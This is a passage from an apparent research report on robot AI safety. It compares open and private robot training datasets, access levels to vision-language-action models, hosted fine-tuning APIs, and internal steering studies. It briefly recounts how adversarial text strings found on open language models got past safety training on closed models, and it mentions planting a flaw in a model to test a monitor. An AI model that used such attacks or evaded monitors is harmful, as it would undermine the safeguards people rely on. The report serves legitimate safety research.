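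Newer datasets are larger and cover harder tasks. In *MM-ABC* (2026), Liang, Chen and colleagues combined eleven public datasets to train a model for mobile robots. One is AgiBot World, with 2,976 hours of data from more than 100 robots in 106 scenes. Another is HIW-500, for which people steered Unitree G1 humanoids around 12 homes in Southeast Asia. Its tasks include washing clothes, restocking a fridge and sweeping the floor, according to BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026). Fang and colleagues released MolmoAct 2 with 720 hours of data from two-armed YAM stations, covering 28 tasks.

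ABC-130K, the dataset behind the ABC experiment, is the largest open collection of teleoperated episodes, with 134,806 averaging 95 seconds each. Folding takes up the most time, at 883 hours, followed by ordinary pick-and-place at 793 and more precise pick-and-place at 736. The rest covers inserting and removing objects, using tools, sorting and tying knots. The recordings include anonymous operator IDs, and 1,552 hours have labels for each step of the task. The download page, XDOF's *ABC-130k*, gives slightly different totals of 3,591 hours and 130,703 episodes, so anyone auditing the data should note which version they used.

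Other open datasets contain no robots and instead show people at work, filmed by cameras on their heads. Reka offers 10,865 hours of household video, and Claru's *Egocentric-100K* describes about 100,000 hours of manual labour, much of it in factories. In November 2026, NVIDIA released 100,000 hours from a collection called Human-1M, which adds head and hand tracking to the video (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*).

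| Dataset | Hours | Robot | Collection method | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | About 100 | WidowX arm | Robot demonstrations | Public |
| DROID | 350 | Franka arm | Teleoperation | Public |
| HIW-500 | Over 500 | Unitree G1 | Whole-body teleoperation | Public, commercial rights on request |
| MolmoAct2-BimanualYAM | 720 | Two YAM arms | Teleoperation | Public |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | AgiBot robots | Robot demonstrations | Public |
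| ABC-130K | 3,553 | Two YAM arms | Teleoperation | Apache 2.0, contact details required |
| RekaDaily-10k | 10,865 | None | Household video | Apache 2.0 |
| Human-1M, released part | 100,000 | None | Video with head and hand tracking | Public |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | None | Head-camera video of manual work | Apache 2.0 |
| Allshire and colleagues' internal data | 7,000 | Robots | Robot demonstrations | Private |
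| Generalist, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | None | Wearable devices | Private |
| Human-1M, the rest | 900,000 | None | As for the released part | Private |

Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, but a newer AgiBot collection has a stricter licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, according to Humanoid Guide's *AgiBot World 2026 Dataset Targets Real-World Humanoid Training*. This licence forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to do so under the same terms. That shouldn't hinder a university researcher, but a company selling safety audits might need permission.

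Hobbyists share data too. Cadene and colleagues report that more than 2,200 contributors had published over 16,000 datasets in the LeRobot format by September 2025. Over half came from SO-100 and SO-101 arms, with an average of about 15 episodes per dataset. The 1,222 public datasets that Fang and colleagues selected for training totaled only 184 hours.

### Half a million private hours

Generalist, a company that builds robot foundation models, has far more data than any open project. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes 270,000 hours of data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, with more than 10,000 hours added every week. By April 2026, when Generalist announced its next model, GEN-1, the total had passed 500,000 hours. Adding 230,000 hours in five months works out to about 10,600 a week, consistent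 with the rate given in November. At that pace, the company takes about two and a half days to collect as many hours as ABC-130K contains.

Dividing one total by the other gives a striking ratio:

$$\frac{500{,}000}{3{,}553}\approx 141$$

But Generalist pretrained GEN-1 without any robot data, using recordings from low-cost devices that people wore as they worked, so the 141-fold difference doesn't mean that the company has that much more robot data. It used robot data only when adapting the model to a particular task, with about one hour for each task. This distinction is easy to miss because the 2025 announcement described the source of the new hours as "our robot data operations".

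Human recordings and teleoperation data are not interchangeable hour for hour. Teleoperation records movements the robot has made, so they are certain to be within its abilities. O'Shei notes that video of human hands lacks the joint forces, touch signals and motor limits of any particular robot, although hand tracking makes the movements easier to convert. Human recordings show faster, more fluid movement than teleoperation, a difference Generalist attributes to teleoperation's delays, poor visibility and lack of force feedback.

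Comparing similar kinds of data gives much smaller ratios:

| Kind of data | Private hours | Open hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of people | 500,000 (Generalist) | 100,000 (Human-1M) | 5 to 1 |
| Robot recordings | Over 10,000 (π0.5) | 3,553 (ABC-130K) | 2.8 to 1 |
| Robot recordings | 7,000 (Allshire and colleagues) | 3,553 (ABC-130K) | 2 to 1 |

These ratios cover only organisations that have revealed how much data they have, and others may have much more. Generalist's devices may also record more detail than NVIDIA's. Even so, the gap in robot recordings is far smaller than 141 to 1, and the gap in tracked human recordings narrowed sharply when NVIDIA released part of Human-1M.

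The six open robot datasets in the first table total about 8,200 hours, close to what π0.5 had, but combining them is hard work. Liang and colleagues had to reconcile different units, coordinate systems and ways of describing a gripper's position. Their sources' stated sizes total more than 17,000 hours, including simulated data, but the final training set had only 5,166. Filtering removed some of the data, and the team may also have left out parts of some datasets for other reasons.

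### What extra data buys

Allshire and colleagues tested whether more pretraining data helps robots with four fiddly tasks: taking a credit card out of a wallet, sorting Lego bricks, capping a pen and unscrewing a bottle. For each task, they trained one policy from scratch, fine-tuned a second from a model pretrained on the 3,500 public hours, and fine-tuned a third from a model pretrained on 7,000 internal hours. On all four tasks, more pretraining data gave a better policy. The larger collection may also have been more varied, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra hours from that of extra variety.

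Generalist looked for a formula. The team pretrained models on different amounts of data, fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks and measured how well they predicted the next action in recordings they hadn't seen. The error followed a power law:

$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of pretraining data, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for example, one doubling would cut the error by 7%, and seven doublings, or 128 times as much data, would cut it by 38%. Starting from ABC-130K's size, the first doubling needs about 3,500 more hours of data, and the seventh needs more than 200,000.

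Prediction error measures a robot's performance only indirectly. Allshire and colleagues found that errors in predicted actions tracked real-world success across their models, but validation loss, another common measure, did not. In Generalist's blind comparisons on real robots, more pretraining data led to higher success rates. NVIDIA reports that increasing the training recordings of people from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled the average task completion rate.

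GEN-1's results are more dramatic but are weaker evidence of how much data helps. On tasks where GEN-0 averaged 64% success, GEN-1 averaged 99%, and a model with no pretraining averaged 19%. Between the two versions, Generalist also added computing power, improved its algorithms and let the model learn from its own attempts. The company had earlier concluded that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume.

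Safety researchers want capable models partly because a clumsy policy can look safer than it is, as in HazardArena. They also can't study the risks of improvisation on a model too weak to improvise. Generalist says GEN-1 improvises in ways that nobody explicitly trained, such as shaking a bag to settle its contents or reaching for a falling object, and acknowledges that this can be a liability as well as a strength. For example, reaching for a falling sponge is helpful, but reaching for a falling knife may not be if a child is nearby.

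### Why companies keep their data

Companies seldom explain why they keep recordings private, and Generalist gives no reason in either of its announcements. The obvious reason is competition, since a rival who could download the recordings would save the money and time needed to make them. At $40 an hour, the labour rate assumed for robot tests, 500,000 hours of recording would cost $20 million before equipment, though wages vary greatly between countries.

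Some companies also sell data. Human Archive's *500hr-samples* is a free sample of a larger collection, with a link to buy the rest. O'Shei sees a similar commercial boundary in NVIDIA's release, which gives academic labs enough data to train serious models while the company keeps nine-tenths of the hours private.

Privacy is a plausible reason too, especially for data recorded in homes, where a head-mounted camera will film family members, medicine packets and letters on the table. In a factory, it may film a customer's production methods. Public releases can deal with some of this. Humaid's *EgoViz-120* (2026) describes 120 hours of recordings whose camera wearers agreed to publication. Software then blurred their faces and those of anyone in the background. But blurring faces doesn't hide an address on an envelope, and people who agreed to help train a company's model may not have agreed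 to let strangers watch the video.

Sharing data under a contract gives its owners more control. *Xperience-10M* has 10,000 hours of first-person recordings, which researchers can download after they sign an agreement and the owners approve their request. A company worried mainly about privacy could share its data with safety researchers in the same way. If its main concern is competition, it would probably still refuse, because a signed agreement is hard to enforce once someone else has the data.

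The size of private datasets is also an obstacle. Generalist describes compressing dozens of petabytes and installing dedicated internet lines to upload its recordings, and few universities could store a copy.

Auditors might not need a copy of a private dataset to study it. Generalist has an internal search tool that finds recordings similar to a written description, which it demonstrated on less than 1% of its pretraining data. With supervised access to a tool like that, an outside researcher could look for cloths near burners or knives near children and report how often they appear, without the company releasing any videos. Generalist does not appear to have offered outsiders this kind of access.

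### Auditing a model through its data

An auditor needs a model's own training data to find out why it misbehaves. If GEN-1 put a dishcloth on a stove, an auditor could not find the cause in ABC-130K. The hour of robot data for the task might not reveal it either, because GEN-1 learned mostly from people wearing recording devices. Some human habits may also be unsafe for a robot to copy. Reaching across somebody at a dinner table is usually harmless because a person can feel a bump and pull back, but the same reach by a steel arm could be dangerous.

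Outsiders can audit how the ABC models and MolmoAct 2 were trained on robot data, because their developers released both that data and the weights. As with OpenVLA, though, outsiders can't inspect the data used to train the original language models. ABC's VLA started from Google's Gemma 3 and MolmoAct 2 is derived from a Qwen model, so unwanted behavior learned from web data would be hard to trace.

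The operator IDs in ABC-130K allow a more detailed audit. Allshire and colleagues fine-tuned a policy to fold T-shirts and included the operator's ID in the instruction. At test time, they prompted it to fold in the style of either a fast, skilled operator or a slower one whose folds were worse. It completed 8 of 10 attempts in the skilled operator's style, 4 of them with high-quality folds, and 5 of 10 in the slower operator's style, 1 of them with a high-quality fold.

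Ten attempts per style are too few to establish the difference in completion rates, but the folds did resemble those of the operator named in the instruction. An auditor may therefore be able to elicit each worker's habits from a model separately. If one operator often swung the arm close to other people, a safety researcher could prompt the model with that operator's ID and see whether it did the same.

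Pretraining ABC's VLA again without suspect episodes would cost about $27,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. ABC-DiT, which contains no large language model, needs about a tenth as much computing per sample. Retraining it with the same number of steps and samples would take about 870 GPU-hours and cost $2,600. A small grant could cover that, but a finding about ABC-DiT might not hold for a VLA.

### Failures, hazards, refusals and people

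Many safety studies need recordings of failures, dangerous situations, robots declining to act and people near robots, but these don't have to come from any particular company. Open datasets contain some recordings of failures and very few of the other kinds.

Failures are scarce partly because developers try to remove them. When Fang and colleagues collected their 720 hours of data, they strictly limited the number of failed retries in each episode. Their cleaned version of DROID keeps only successful episodes. They also discarded hobbyists' datasets that appeared to record tests of a policy, where a safety researcher would expect to find mistakes. Liang and colleagues removed stretches with implausible speeds or movements outside the robot's workspace. Some of these stretches probably reflect sensor errors, but others could show the kind of motion that action safety researchers study.

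The best open sources of failures are recordings of tests, such as those from RoboArena and the ABC project. When Allshire and colleagues compared model designs, the best two averaged about 33% full success, so many of the ABC recordings should show incomplete attempts. In one example, the policy misses a bottle but continues to the bin as if holding the bottle. The team attributes this to the policy relying too heavily on its previous movements and ignoring its camera images. The same fault could stop a robot from responding to a hand that has just appeared in its path.

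Most of these failures are ordinary, such as dropping a bottle, and provide little evidence about whether a robot makes safe decisions. A researcher would have to watch the recordings and label any that show a robot doing something harmful.

Hazards appear in open data mainly as everyday objects. The tasks in ABC-130K include putting plugs into sockets, sorting pills and organising chemistry equipment, and one task in the MolmoAct 2 dataset is packing medication. In nearly all such recordings, an operator does a sensible task in the normal way, so a model can learn from them how to put a plug into a socket, but not that it shouldn't put a fork there. Researchers could adapt HazardArena's method of pairing safe and hazardous scenes by taking the safe half of each pair from ABC-130K and recording only the hazardous half, with the power disconnected.

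**Refusals** are harder to find. None of the open robot datasets in the table lists refusing an instruction among its tasks, which is unsurprising because their makers wanted examples of robots doing tasks. Standard cleaning methods would also tend to delete refusals. Liang and colleagues reject episodes in which the robot mostly stays still. Fang and colleagues cut idle periods from DROID and, in their own recordings, limit how long an operator may do nothing. A robot that refuses to put a cloth on a stove by keeping its arm still looks the same as one whose operator has paused. Published refusals should therefore be clearly labeled, and training on them requires switching off these filters.

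People are largely missing from robot recordings. The ABC stations have white walls on three sides, which keep the background plain and make tests more consistent but also keep bystanders out of view. *Humanoid Everyday* notes that earlier humanoid datasets often lacked interaction between people and robots. HIW-500 comes from real homes, so residents may sometimes walk past, but the tasks BitRobot lists are all about objects and housework and don't include interactions such as handing somebody a knife or stopping for a child.

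First-person video of households probably shows more people. Researchers could use it to test whether a model notices a toddler near a stove, but not how a robot would move in response. Blurring faces to protect privacy also hides where people are looking, and a robot may need that information to judge whether a child has seen the knife in its gripper.

Private collections from thousands of homes must contain many accidents and passers-by, but outsiders cannot count them. Recording new episodes may be a quicker way to get safety data than waiting for companies to release that footage. If the new episodes were as long as those in ABC-130K and each needed a minute to set up, recording 1,000 of them would take 43 hours and cost about $1,700 in labour. A thousand episodes is enough for a useful set of refusals and staged hazards, with mannequins in place of children. A researcher could publish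 the set in the LeRobot format, which thousands of hobbyists already use.

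## What open robot models allow that hosted ones do not

A researcher who has recorded a thousand refusals still needs a model to train on them. Some developers let anyone download their models, some rent them out over the internet, and some only show videos. A rented model may be enough for a company that just wants its robot to work, but safety researchers often need to know why the robot did something, which requires more access.

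### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, a company publishes only video demonstrations. Viewers can look for close calls, but the company chose the scenes, and nobody outside it can change a scene, for example by putting a hot stove beside a towel rail, and run the robot again.

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. The customer's robot sends it camera images and joint positions over the internet and receives movement commands. Researchers can test the model's behaviour on a real arm, or in a simulator if the model can control the simulated robot. If the service also offers fine-tuning, they can try some kinds of safety training. But they see only the commands the model returns, so if the robot keeps a cloth off the stove, they can't look inside the network to find out whether the model recognised the burner.

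Researchers can run their own copy of a model with open weights. They can record the activity in every layer, change it and see how the robot arm's movement changes. They can also calculate how each pixel of a camera image affects the planned movement, which makes it much quicker to find a sticker or shadow that causes the robot to move a cloth the wrong way. They can plant a flaw in the model to test whether a monitor catches it, without asking a provider to host a dangerous model. And because a downloaded file doesn't change, another team can repeat the experiment on the same model years later.

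To trace a bad habit to its source, researchers also need the training data and code.

| Access | Testing behaviour | Interpreting internals | Training for safety | Auditing training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Only by watching videos | No | No | No |
| Hosted service | Yes, if the terms allow it | No | Only if the service offers fine-tuning | Only the data the user uploads |
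| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, starting from the finished model | No |
| Open weights, data and code | Yes | Yes | Yes, from any stage of training | Yes |

### Open and closed models in December 2026

OpenVLA came out in 2024 with its weights, robot data and code. Many later developers released less. Fang and colleagues write that the leading VLAs are closed and that the few exceptions release weights alone. Physical Intelligence has gone slightly further. Its public repository, *openpi*, has weights for π0, π0.5 and a token-based version called π0-FAST, along with code for fine-tuning, but not the 10,000-plus hours of robot data they were trained on. The repository supports only the part of π0.5 that outputs movements, whereas the original model could also write out its next step in words. Outsiders therefore do not get that stage, which would have been fairly easy to monitor.

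MolmoAct 2 is much more open. Ai2 released the weights on 5 May 2026, then added the training code, every training dataset and recordings of its own tests on 28 May. The model is built on a vision-language model that Ai2 had trained further on about 3 million examples of spatial reasoning. Its action expert takes intermediate results from each layer of the vision-language model as input. Researchers could block or edit these results to see which information changes the movement.

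A variant called MolmoAct 2-Think also estimates how far away things are, updating the estimate only where the scene has changed. A researcher could use these estimates to check whether the model had detected a hand near the gripper, but not whether it had detected that a burner was hot, because heat doesn't change a burner's distance. The model also plans 10 to 30 moves and carries them all out before planning again, which Ai2 acknowledges is a weakness. This is a safety problem because the model can't adjust if someone reaches in halfway through.

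NVIDIA's GR00T 2 could become the most capable open model. Maldonado (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, that the weights were due in December but had no licence yet. NVIDIA still called the model open on 1 December but does not appear to have released the weights by 5 December. 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that NVIDIA trained it on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of people using handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. The company has published 100,000 hours of human video, about a quarter of what it used, so outsiders could audit only part of the training data.

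Generalist offers its closed model, GEN-1, only to early-access partners. Figure, which makes humanoids, shows its Helix models working on its own robots but does not appear to offer them to outside researchers. Developers can use Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans tasks and leaves the movement to another model, through the Gemini API, according to iClarified's *Google DeepMind Launches Gemini Robotics ER 2 With Multi-Robot Collaboration* (2026). But Google keeps the weights of its VLAs private, including the one that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls Google's most capable.

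| Model | What outsiders get | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Weights, robot data, code | MIT for code, Llama 2 terms for weights |
| SmolVLA | Weights, robot data, code | Apache 2.0 |
| ABC models | Weights, robot data, code | Apache 2.0 for data, Gemma terms for the VLA's base model |
| MolmoAct 2 | Weights, data, code | Not named in Ai2's announcement |
| π0 and π0.5 | Weights, fine-tuning code | Apache 2.0 for code, Gemma terms for the base model |
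| GR00T 2 | Weights and code, planned for December 2026 | None announced by 18 November |
| Latest π models | Hosted fine-tuning and use, by application | No public terms |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Hosted use | Google's API terms |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Use by selected testers | Private |
| GEN-1 | Use by early-access partners | Private |
| Helix | Demonstrations | None |

Academic researchers could work under any of the open licences in the table. The Llama 2 and Gemma terms prohibit certain uses, so a company selling safety audits would want to read them closely.

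### Physical Intelligence's API

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers use its newest models, which it hasn't released as open weights. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) sets out how the service works:

1. A developer joins a waitlist for the beta.
2. Once accepted, they upload demonstrations from their own robot.
3. They start a fine-tuning run on computers that Physical Intelligence manages.
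4. Their robot then sends requests to the fine-tuned model over the internet.
5. They use the robot's failures to decide what to record next, and repeat.

One early user, the robot maker Almond, spent four days on this cycle and got a two-armed robot to smooth the edges of spacers used in its own assembly. Most of the other early projects also ran over the internet, from sites as far apart as Japan and Switzerland, and some had network problems. Safety testers would have to watch for these problems, because a dropped connection can stop a robot short of the stove and make it look cautious.

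Physical Intelligence does not appear to have published terms for the beta by early December, so it is unclear whether customers may use the API for safety testing. Other companies' terms suggest that the company might restrict or allow it. OpenAI's *business terms* forbid customers from trying to discover the underlying components of its services, which could rule out some attempts to infer a model's internals from its outputs. The *Robot Operating Terms of Service* of Intrinsic, a robot software company, instead require customers to test and monitor their robots for safe operation. Applicants to Physical Intelligence have to explain what they want to do, according to 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, so a safety researcher could ask about testing when applying. The company hasn't published a price for the API.

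Physical Intelligence describes a service that takes in data and sends back movements. It doesn't mention letting customers see the models' weights or internal activity, so these don't seem to be visible. The company also says it can update the underlying models rapidly, which is good for customers who want a better robot but could prevent researchers from repeating a test unless they can keep using an old version.

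Fine-tuning also makes the results harder to interpret. Each customer tests a model trained partly on their own recordings, so an unsafe act could come from the original model or from those recordings. A researcher could fine-tune two copies on demonstrations recorded by different operators and see whether both put the cloth on the stove. If both did, the behavior would more likely come from the original model, or from something missing from both sets of recordings.

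Safety researchers who upload test scenes to a model provider risk having the next model trained on them. An engineer quoted by 钛媒体 has a similar worry for commercial customers, that Physical Intelligence could train on a customer's data and pass the benefit to competitors. Researchers could leave some hazardous scenes out of the upload, but the provider would still receive camera images whenever the robot was tested on them.

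Two other companies offer similar services. Li Yuan (2026) reports in *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？* that Dream Labs charges by how long a robot works, and that Dexmal lets customers train on corrections an operator makes when the robot goes wrong. Dexmal can also train a second model to score each frame of past attempts, then use the scores to improve the policy. For safety training, this model would have to give a low score to an attempt that finished the task by doing something dangerous.

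### How far open models trail

Ai2 provides the most direct comparison between recent open models. It hired Cortex AI to test five policies on eight two-handed tasks, such as putting away tools and returning a test tube to its tray. MolmoAct 2 had the highest average score, 0.51, and came first on seven tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, scored 0.36 and π0.5 scored 0.32. The other two policies scored 0.16 and 0.05.

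This test was not fully independent, because Cortex AI had also helped collect MolmoAct 2's training data, and Fang and colleagues list the company among their affiliations. It used two-armed YAM stations, a type of robot that appears in 720 hours of that training data. That training helps anyone who owns a YAM station, but it makes the result a poor guide to how the models compare on other robots. A descendant of a 2024 model also beat π0.5, which is surprising and may mean that the setup or the fine-tuning didn't suit π0.5.

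Ai2's own tests on a Franka arm are a useful second check because the models had no extra training for the tasks, which included putting a knife into a box. MolmoAct 2 succeeded 87.1% of the time on average, against 45.2% for π0.5, with 15 trials per task.

MolmoAct 2's 0.51 and GEN-1's 99% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that closed models are twice as good. Generalist chose its own tasks, trained for each one on its own robots, and acknowledges that other tasks it tried didn't reach 99%. Its published averages for the older models correspond to just three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Cortex AI used different tasks and a different scoring system.

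A model's score can vary widely with the choice of test. π0.5 succeeded 10.3% of the time on Ai2's simulated household benchmark, completed 43% of attempts in RoboChallenge after fine-tuning, and reached 45.2% on Ai2's Franka arm. A fair comparison would give each model the same training data, robot and scenes. As 钛媒体 points out, Physical Intelligence's API makes this possible for its private models. To run the same comparison on Generalist's models, a tester would have to be accepted as a partner.

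In the nearest thing to a direct comparison, GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, while π0 had taken about 34 seconds to fold an identical one. But π0 dates from 2024 and GEN-1 from April 2026, so the test doesn't show how far today's open models trail GEN-1.

Release dates suggest that, as of December 2026, open models trailed Physical Intelligence's private ones by roughly 20 months at most. The best open model is at least as good as π0.5, which the company announced in April 2025. MolmoAct 2 probably narrows the gap. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, which 钛媒体 says matched the company's earlier specialist models on several tasks. If MolmoAct 2 is halfway between π0.5 and π0.7, open models are about 14 months behind. Nobody appears to have compared MolmoAct 2 with π0.7, so that figure is little more than a guess, and the true gap could be only a few months.

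GR00T 2 could shrink it further. In NVIDIA's tests on 50 tasks the target robot had never done, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% after five demonstrations per task. Because NVIDIA ran these tests itself, the results can't be ranked against GEN-1's either.

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose hosted model, scored 74.8% on the robot benchmark RoboLab-120, according to 易, but took 18.56 seconds per decision. A fast version of GR00T 2 predicts an action in about 0.124 seconds, roughly 1/150 of that time. A researcher studying how a robot plans might learn more from Astra, but it is far too slow for testing how a robot reacts to a hand darting toward a burner.

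### What it takes to run and fine-tune an open model

Memory is usually the first limit. A model with $N$ parameters, stored at $b$ bytes each, needs at least $N \times b$ bytes just to load. π0.5 has 3.62 billion parameters, so at the common setting of two bytes each it needs

$$3.62\times10^{9}\times 2 \approx 7.2\ \text{GB}$$

plus room for images and intermediate results. Full fine-tuning takes far more, because the computer also stores a gradient for each parameter, a more precise copy of the parameter, and two running averages that the training method uses. In a typical setup, that comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or about 58 GB before counting intermediate results. This fits Physical Intelligence's advice to use more than 70 GB. LoRA fine-tuning fits on a gaming card because it needs those extras only for the small set of added parameters.

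MolmoAct 2 takes about 180 milliseconds to plan a batch of moves on an H100, or 790 when it also estimates depth, according to Ai2. Rebuilding parts of the model takes more hardware. Fang and colleagues used 16 H100s just to teach its vision-language model spatial reasoning.

Interpretability work can also require a lot of storage. The language model inside π0.5 has 18 layers and represents each piece of an image with 2,048 numbers per layer. Three camera images make 768 pieces, so saving all these numbers for one step takes about 57 MB at two bytes each. At one step per second, a 95-second episode would take 5.4 GB and a thousand such episodes more than 5 TB. Saving three layers instead of 18 would cut that to about 900 GB, which fits on a cheap drive.

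In December 2026, Multiverse Computing released Ash, a pair of compressed models based on π0.5. Both are about 60% smaller than the original, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026), and anyone can download the weights, as らぼまる's *Multiverse Computing、Ash公開 エッジPC動作、推論高速化* (2026) notes. Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that both models run in about 2.9 GB of memory on an 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer that fits inside a robot. The original ran out of memory on the same computer at full precision. The article also reports that the Ash models make about four decisions a second and use about 5 joules for each, or 20 watts in all.

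Ash-Droid, one of two compressed versions of π0.5, scored 30.8% on a simulated benchmark where the original π0.5 scored 20.5%. Most of the improvement came from extra training, since a full-size π0.5 with similar training scored 29.9%. In a separate test of the other version, compression made almost no difference: the model scored 53.7% before it and 53.9% after.

For safety researchers, Ash makes it cheaper to run a capable policy and a monitor on the robot, without relying on a network. But Multiverse measured task success only in simulation, and equal success rates don't show that compression preserved the model's cautious behavior. If the original model learned from a few web examples to keep a cloth off a burner, compression could remove that knowledge without affecting ordinary chores. Researchers can test for this directly because the weights of Ash and the original model are public.

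### Whether findings hold for private models

An obvious objection to studying open models is that companies are using different ones. Physical Intelligence says a private π model controls a wheel loader with nobody in the cab as it fills a dump truck in Utah. A study of π0.5 handling dishcloths on a table may reveal little about that machine.

The objection is particularly serious for GEN-1. Generalist trained it from scratch, mostly on recordings of people, so a technique for finding the concepts a VLA inherits from a vision-language model might find nothing in GEN-1. GEN-1 also learns from its own attempts, which could teach it shortcuts that no operator demonstrated. Generalist says it's more accurate to call GEN-1 a system than a model, because much of its performance depends on software around the weights. That software could prevent failures that the network would otherwise cause,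 or introduce new ones.

Experience with language models suggests that some findings from open models carry over to closed ones and others don't. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that got past safety training, then tried them on closed models. In their best setup, the attack worked about 87% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. Nobody could have predicted which closed model would resist from tests on the open models alone.

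Findings from π0.5 are more likely to carry over to the private π models, which come from the same company and probably share much of its design, though some kinds of findings should carry over better than others. A "hot burner" signal will almost certainly be in a different place in a newer network, but the method used to find it in π0.5 might work if the company ran it. Refusal demonstrations are easier to reuse, because a researcher can upload the same recordings to the API. An unsafe habit in an open model is a good reason to look for the same habit in a private one, but finding no unsafe habits in the open model is weak evidence that the private one is safe.

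Researchers could measure how well findings on π0.5 carry over to a private π model by fine-tuning both on the same demonstrations, π0.5 on their own computer and the private model through the API. They would then run both on the same arm with the same hazards. If π0.5 committed to the hazardous action in 20% of trials and the private model in 10%, about 200 trials of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. At two minutes per trial and $40 an hour, the labour would take about 13 hours and cost $530, plus whatever Physical Intelligence charges. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

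Some findings about open models matter even if they don't carry over to hosted ones, because people are starting to use open models for real work. According to Ai2, a Stanford laboratory has been piloting MolmoAct 2 to move samples and operate equipment in gene-editing experiments. If the model tends to set samples down next to hot objects, an outside researcher can find this by studying the same weights the laboratory downloaded, unless the laboratory's fine-tuning has changed the behavior.

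## What safety researchers have done with the access they have

Anyone with a suitable computer has been able to download a capable VLA since OpenVLA came out in 2024. The safety studies published since then show which models, datasets and robots researchers used, and whether the researchers came from robotics or alignment.

### Steering a robot from inside the model

A VLA outputs only movements, but it may still use concepts such as "slow" that it learned before its robot training. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, asked whether such concepts affect how a robot moves, and whether researchers could use them to change its behaviour without retraining. They worked on the feed-forward blocks found in every layer of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each block outputs a weighted sum:

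$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

The vectors $w_i$ stay fixed once training ends. The weights $f_i(x)$ depend on the input $x$ and determine how much each vector contributes. Steering takes four steps:

1. Use the model's own output stage to turn each vector $w_i$ into a ranking of words. In π0-FAST, the top words for one vector included "slow", "slowest" and "calm".
2. Group vectors with similar top words, by hand or with a clustering program.
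3. While the robot is running, set $f_i(x)$ to a fixed number, such as 10, for every vector in the chosen group, whatever the cameras show.
4. Let the rest of the network run as usual. The boosted vectors change the layer's output and, through later layers, the movement.

The team first tried this on OpenVLA in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Over ten tasks, with ten runs per task at each setting, the gripper moved 28% farther on average when they boosted "fast" vectors than when they boosted "slow" ones. They then tried it on π0-FAST controlling a UR5, an industrial arm. The model had not been trained on their setup, so they fine-tuned it on 75 recorded episodes of the arm carrying a toy penguin at different heights and 120 of the arm carrying a toy seal at different speeds.

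On the real arm, steering worked in only one direction. Boosting "low" produced the lowest paths and boosting "slow" produced the smallest movements, but boosting "high" or "fast" gave results much like no steering. In the speed test, the team calculated the steered movements while the arm carried out the unsteered ones, so the arm never slowed down. The "slow" group also included vectors for "safe". An alignment researcher could follow up by boosting "safe" alone to see whether the robot takes more care near a hot burner.

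Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, wanted to steer toward a particular target without making the robot worse at its task. They fitted an "observer", which estimates some quantity $\xi$, such as how high the arm will lift an object, from a layer's average activity $x$:

$$\hat{\xi}=W^{\top}x+b$$

If the estimate exceeds a chosen limit $\xi_{\max}$, a "controller" adds the smallest change that brings it back to the limit:

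$$u=(\xi_{\max}-\hat{\xi})\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^{2}}$$

If the estimate is within the limit, the controller does nothing. This guarantees only that the estimate is in range, so the team still had to test what the robot did. They ran π0.5 on a real arm of the type used for DROID, with 50 runs per method on each task:

| Preferred choice | No steering | Reworded instruction | Method of Häon and colleagues | Observer and controller |
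|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle, not its rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The blender and oven results are among the best evidence so far that researchers can influence decision safety from inside a VLA. However, the researchers supplied the controller with the safe choice by labelling the unsteered runs they used to fit the observer. Without steering, π0.5 chose between the objects about as well as a coin toss, so the results give no evidence that it had learned that a fork doesn't belong in a blender. The test also ended once the arm had handled the object. Even 50 safe choices out of 50 are consistent with an unsafe choice in up to about 6% of attempts.

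For limits on lifting height, the team found that clipping the arm's commands also worked well. Internal steering is therefore more useful for decision safety, such as choosing between a fork and a banana, because limits on height or speed can't control that choice.

The experiment was fairly cheap for a lab that already had the arm. Four methods were each run 50 times on three tasks, for a total of 600 trials. At two minutes per trial and $40 an hour, that comes to 20 hours of labour, costing $800. π0.5 ran on a single RTX 5090, and steering added about 1% to its computing time.

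### Sparse autoencoders and the shortage of robot data

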